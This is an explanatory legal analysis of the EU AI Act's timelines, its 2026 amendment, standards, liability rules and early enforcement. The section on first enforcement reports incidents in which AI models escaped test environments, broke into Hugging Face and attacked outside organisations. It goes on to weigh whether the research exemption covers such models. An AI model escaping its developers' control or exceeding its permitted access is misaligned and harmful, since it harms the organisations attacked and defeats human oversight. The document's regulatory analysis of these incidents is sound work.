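Suppose a company has sold software since 2023 that monitors the emotions of call-centre workers. Emotion recognition at work is one of the original bans, so from 2 February 2025 the company could no longer sell the software, and employers who had already bought it could no longer use it, even though it was legal when it went on sale. If the company or its customers carried on, they have risked fines since 2 August 2025.

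The provider of a general-purpose model released in May 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for such models, including publishing a summary of the training data. A competitor that released a model in September 2025 had to meet them immediately, and the Commission has been able to fine it for breaches since August 2026. Article 111 does not specify how far the provider can develop the older model before it counts as a new one and loses the grace period. The extra time covers only the model, so the provider of a chatbot built on it has had to ensure since 2 August 2026 that users know they are dealing with AI.

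Providers of image generators released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their images so that others could detect them as AI-generated, no matter how many users the generators had. Providers of generators released after 2 August had to do this from the first day, so the duty applied to a generator released in September about three months before it applied to the older ones. Recital 38 of the amending law puts this grace period at four months. A Council press release, republished by the EU's diplomatic service as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts it at three months but gives the correct end date.

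Both image generators became subject to the new bans on 2 December. A provider breaks these bans if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the product was not intended for sexual images. So even a provider that had marked every image correctly might have had to add filters or withdraw its product that day.

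A hiring tool that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, which covers recruitment. If the tool is first sold in November 2027, the provider can keep selling it unchanged, because it reached the market before the rules apply on 2 December. Under the original Act, the cut-off was August 2026, so the tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

In March 2028 the provider redesigns the tool. New colours or a faster search function would probably not affect the exemption. If the provider replaces the ranking method, or extends the tool from sorting CVs to scoring video interviews, the change is very likely significant. The new version must then meet all the high-risk requirements and pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. On the most natural reading, employers who keep the old version would remain exempt. Those who install the new one take on the duties of a user of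 a high-risk system, such as human oversight.

If a public authority uses the same tool, the March 2028 redesign also brings the duties forward to that date, because it is a significant change. Without such a change, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030, whereas a private employer could keep using the unchanged tool indefinitely. The Commission's FAQ gives the deadline for public authorities as 31 December 2030, which is the deadline for the large EU databases, and still uses the old cut-off of August 2026.

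The 2030 deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities". A tool marketed to ministries or city councils clearly falls within that wording. It is less clear whether the deadline applies when a council buys a product designed and advertised only for private firms. The consequences of missing the deadline will vary by country, because each country decides how far authorities may fine its own public bodies.

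## What adoption settled and what it left to later decisions

When the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in May 2024, it settled the Act's wording but left many questions to standards bodies, the European Commission and national governments. Some questions about the Act's reach will have no firm answer until an authority or a court applies it to a real case.

### What the text fixed

The Act binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that member states cannot impose their own restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly permits them. For example, a government could not require a national licence for credit-scoring software in addition to the Act's own checks.

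The Act also sets out the bans, the duties of general-purpose model providers and the maximum fines, so companies could read them in 2024 without waiting for later decisions. Besides the limits of 7% and 3% of turnover, it sets a lower limit of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities false or incomplete information.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. This spares developers 27 different national interpretations, but if the Commission is short of staff or reluctant to act, no national authority can enforce those rules in its place.

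The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission cannot narrow that exclusion through guidelines, though a court may have to decide what "exclusively" means.

### Standards, codes and guidelines

The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, to supply the detail. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, authorities must presume that a provider following it complies with the duties it covers. Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way, which is harder for a small company.

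The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act's adoption, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to Marcelin. The first standard appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its compliance work, so there is still no agreed European measure of accuracy or robustness under the Act. The Commission can write "common specifications" in place of standards, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that these were also late.

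By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers instead have a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, about three weeks before the developers' duties began. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

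Marcelin notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, so the Commission is generous in presenting the code as a comparable compliance tool. Developers can cite the code as evidence that they meet their duties, but the Commission can still conclude that the law required more. Developers that did not sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that power, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect".

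Companies also need guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A system used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself, documents the decision and registers the system. Software that converts CVs into a common format is probably exempt, while software that ranks applicants is high-risk, but many products are harder to classify. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, and in July the lawmakers still listed guidance among the overdue support.

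### National authorities and compensation

Governments had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Lawmakers cited delays in doing so as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but the delays also affect rules that already apply. National authorities enforce most of the bans, so a company in a country without a working authority can break them with little risk of a fine. The 2026 amendment also gave governments another year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes.

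The Act provides for fines but does not give people a right to compensation for harm, which recital 9 leaves to other laws. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the harmful output. This would have helped, for example, a job applicant who suspected that a biased tool had rejected them but could not see how it worked.

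The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, and sets its own rules on disclosing evidence. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected applicant still has to rely on anti-discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on fault.

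### How the 2026 amendment reopened the text

Parliament and the Council can amend anything they have adopted, and they began amending the AI Act within two years. The 2026 amendment moved dates and also changed several rules that had seemed final.

It added the two bans on AI-generated sexual material. The lawmakers pointed to the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption. The ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoonish images. Developers may still build models capable of producing banned material. Users break either ban only if they use a system for the prohibited purpose.

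The duty to train staff became weaker. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among the people who operate their systems. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An authority would struggle to prove a breach unless a company had done almost nothing.

Most of the Act no longer applies to the machinery sector, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

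The amendment also widened the powers of the Commission's AI Office, which now has exclusive power over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while German authorities supervise a recruitment tool that a German start-up builds on an OpenAI model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas in any case, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

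Another change lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Providers of other systems and models, and companies that use AI, may now do it too if it is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and as less stable for that reason. So far the instability has mostly affected the high-risk rules. The amendment left the original bans and the main duties of model providers unchanged.

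### Whether the EU adopted the Act too early

The postponement strengthened the complaint that the EU adopted the Act before anyone could apply it. The argument has four premises:

1. Lawmakers should impose detailed duties on companies only if the companies can find out what compliance requires.
2. The high-risk duties are too general for companies to know this without standards and guidelines.
3. In May 2024 these did not exist, yet the Act set fixed dates for the duties.
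4. They did not arrive in time, and the EU had to postpone the duties.

Defenders of the Act can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. Since the 1980s, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for products and left standards bodies to supply the technical detail afterwards. CEN and CENELEC could hardly have finished standards for a law whose wording was still under negotiation. Standards are also voluntary, so their absence makes compliance harder but not impossible. The bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models did not depend on harmonised standards and began on time in 2025. If the Council had waited for the first standard, those rules would not have existed before October 2026.

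This reply works for the Act as a whole but is weaker for the high-risk rules. Standards for lifts or toys could draw on decades of engineering practice and dealt mainly with physical hazards. Standards for AI must also address bias and other threats to fundamental rights, and there is much less agreement on what to measure there. The lawmakers could have foreseen this in 2024. Their mistake was to set a start date for the high-risk rules regardless of whether the standards were ready.

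The bans and the rules for model providers took effect on time, but the Commission published its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans did, and providers had only a few weeks to study the code of practice before their rules applied.

The Commission was slow to accept that the timetable would fail. In September 2025 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, opposed a delay and stressed that standards and national authorities had to be ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

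Critics disagree about what was wrong with the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU gained time, but companies will face the same burden later. That is largely true of the technical requirements, and the European Parliament presented the amendment as preserving the Act's main provisions. But Raposo understates the relief for machinery makers and for smaller companies, which may now use simpler documentation and quality management.

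In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about the effect of a delay on fundamental rights. They asked the lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The grace period for existing products strengthens this objection, because it now also covers tools first sold between August 2026 and December 2027, for which the delay may last much longer than 16 months.

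### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after two companies disclosed serious incidents. In July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

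The Commission first used its powers later in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after it judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

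On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Virkkunen said the same day that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, which are AI systems that act on their own outside their developers' control (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

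By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

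### Whether the research exemption covers escaped models

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore considers such tests outside the Act, which he said "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". An unnamed Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission will not police testing itself but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both spoke to Euronews and are quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

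The official's test is sensible policy but hard to find in the Act's wording. The exemption ends when a company releases a model or puts it into service, and an escape does not count as either. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a model involved in an incident was already on the EU market, its provider could not easily claim that the exemption covered everything the provider did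 with that model.

That argument is weaker for a model the company never released. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Lawyers disagree about such models. The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that they are generally outside the Act if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal models and tests them against the research exceptions.

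Weil's two conditions could matter in these cases. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products may be essential to those products, and a break-in that exposes personal data affects the rights of the people whose data is exposed.

If the exemption fully covers unreleased models, the AI Office may learn of an escape only when the developer chooses to disclose it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable.

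The Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August, so the rule against retroactive penalties may protect OpenAI unless its safeguards were still inadequate after that date. The Commission can also fine providers that give incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Their ruling on the exemption would bind the Commission in later cases, whereas an investigation that ended without a decision would leave the question open.
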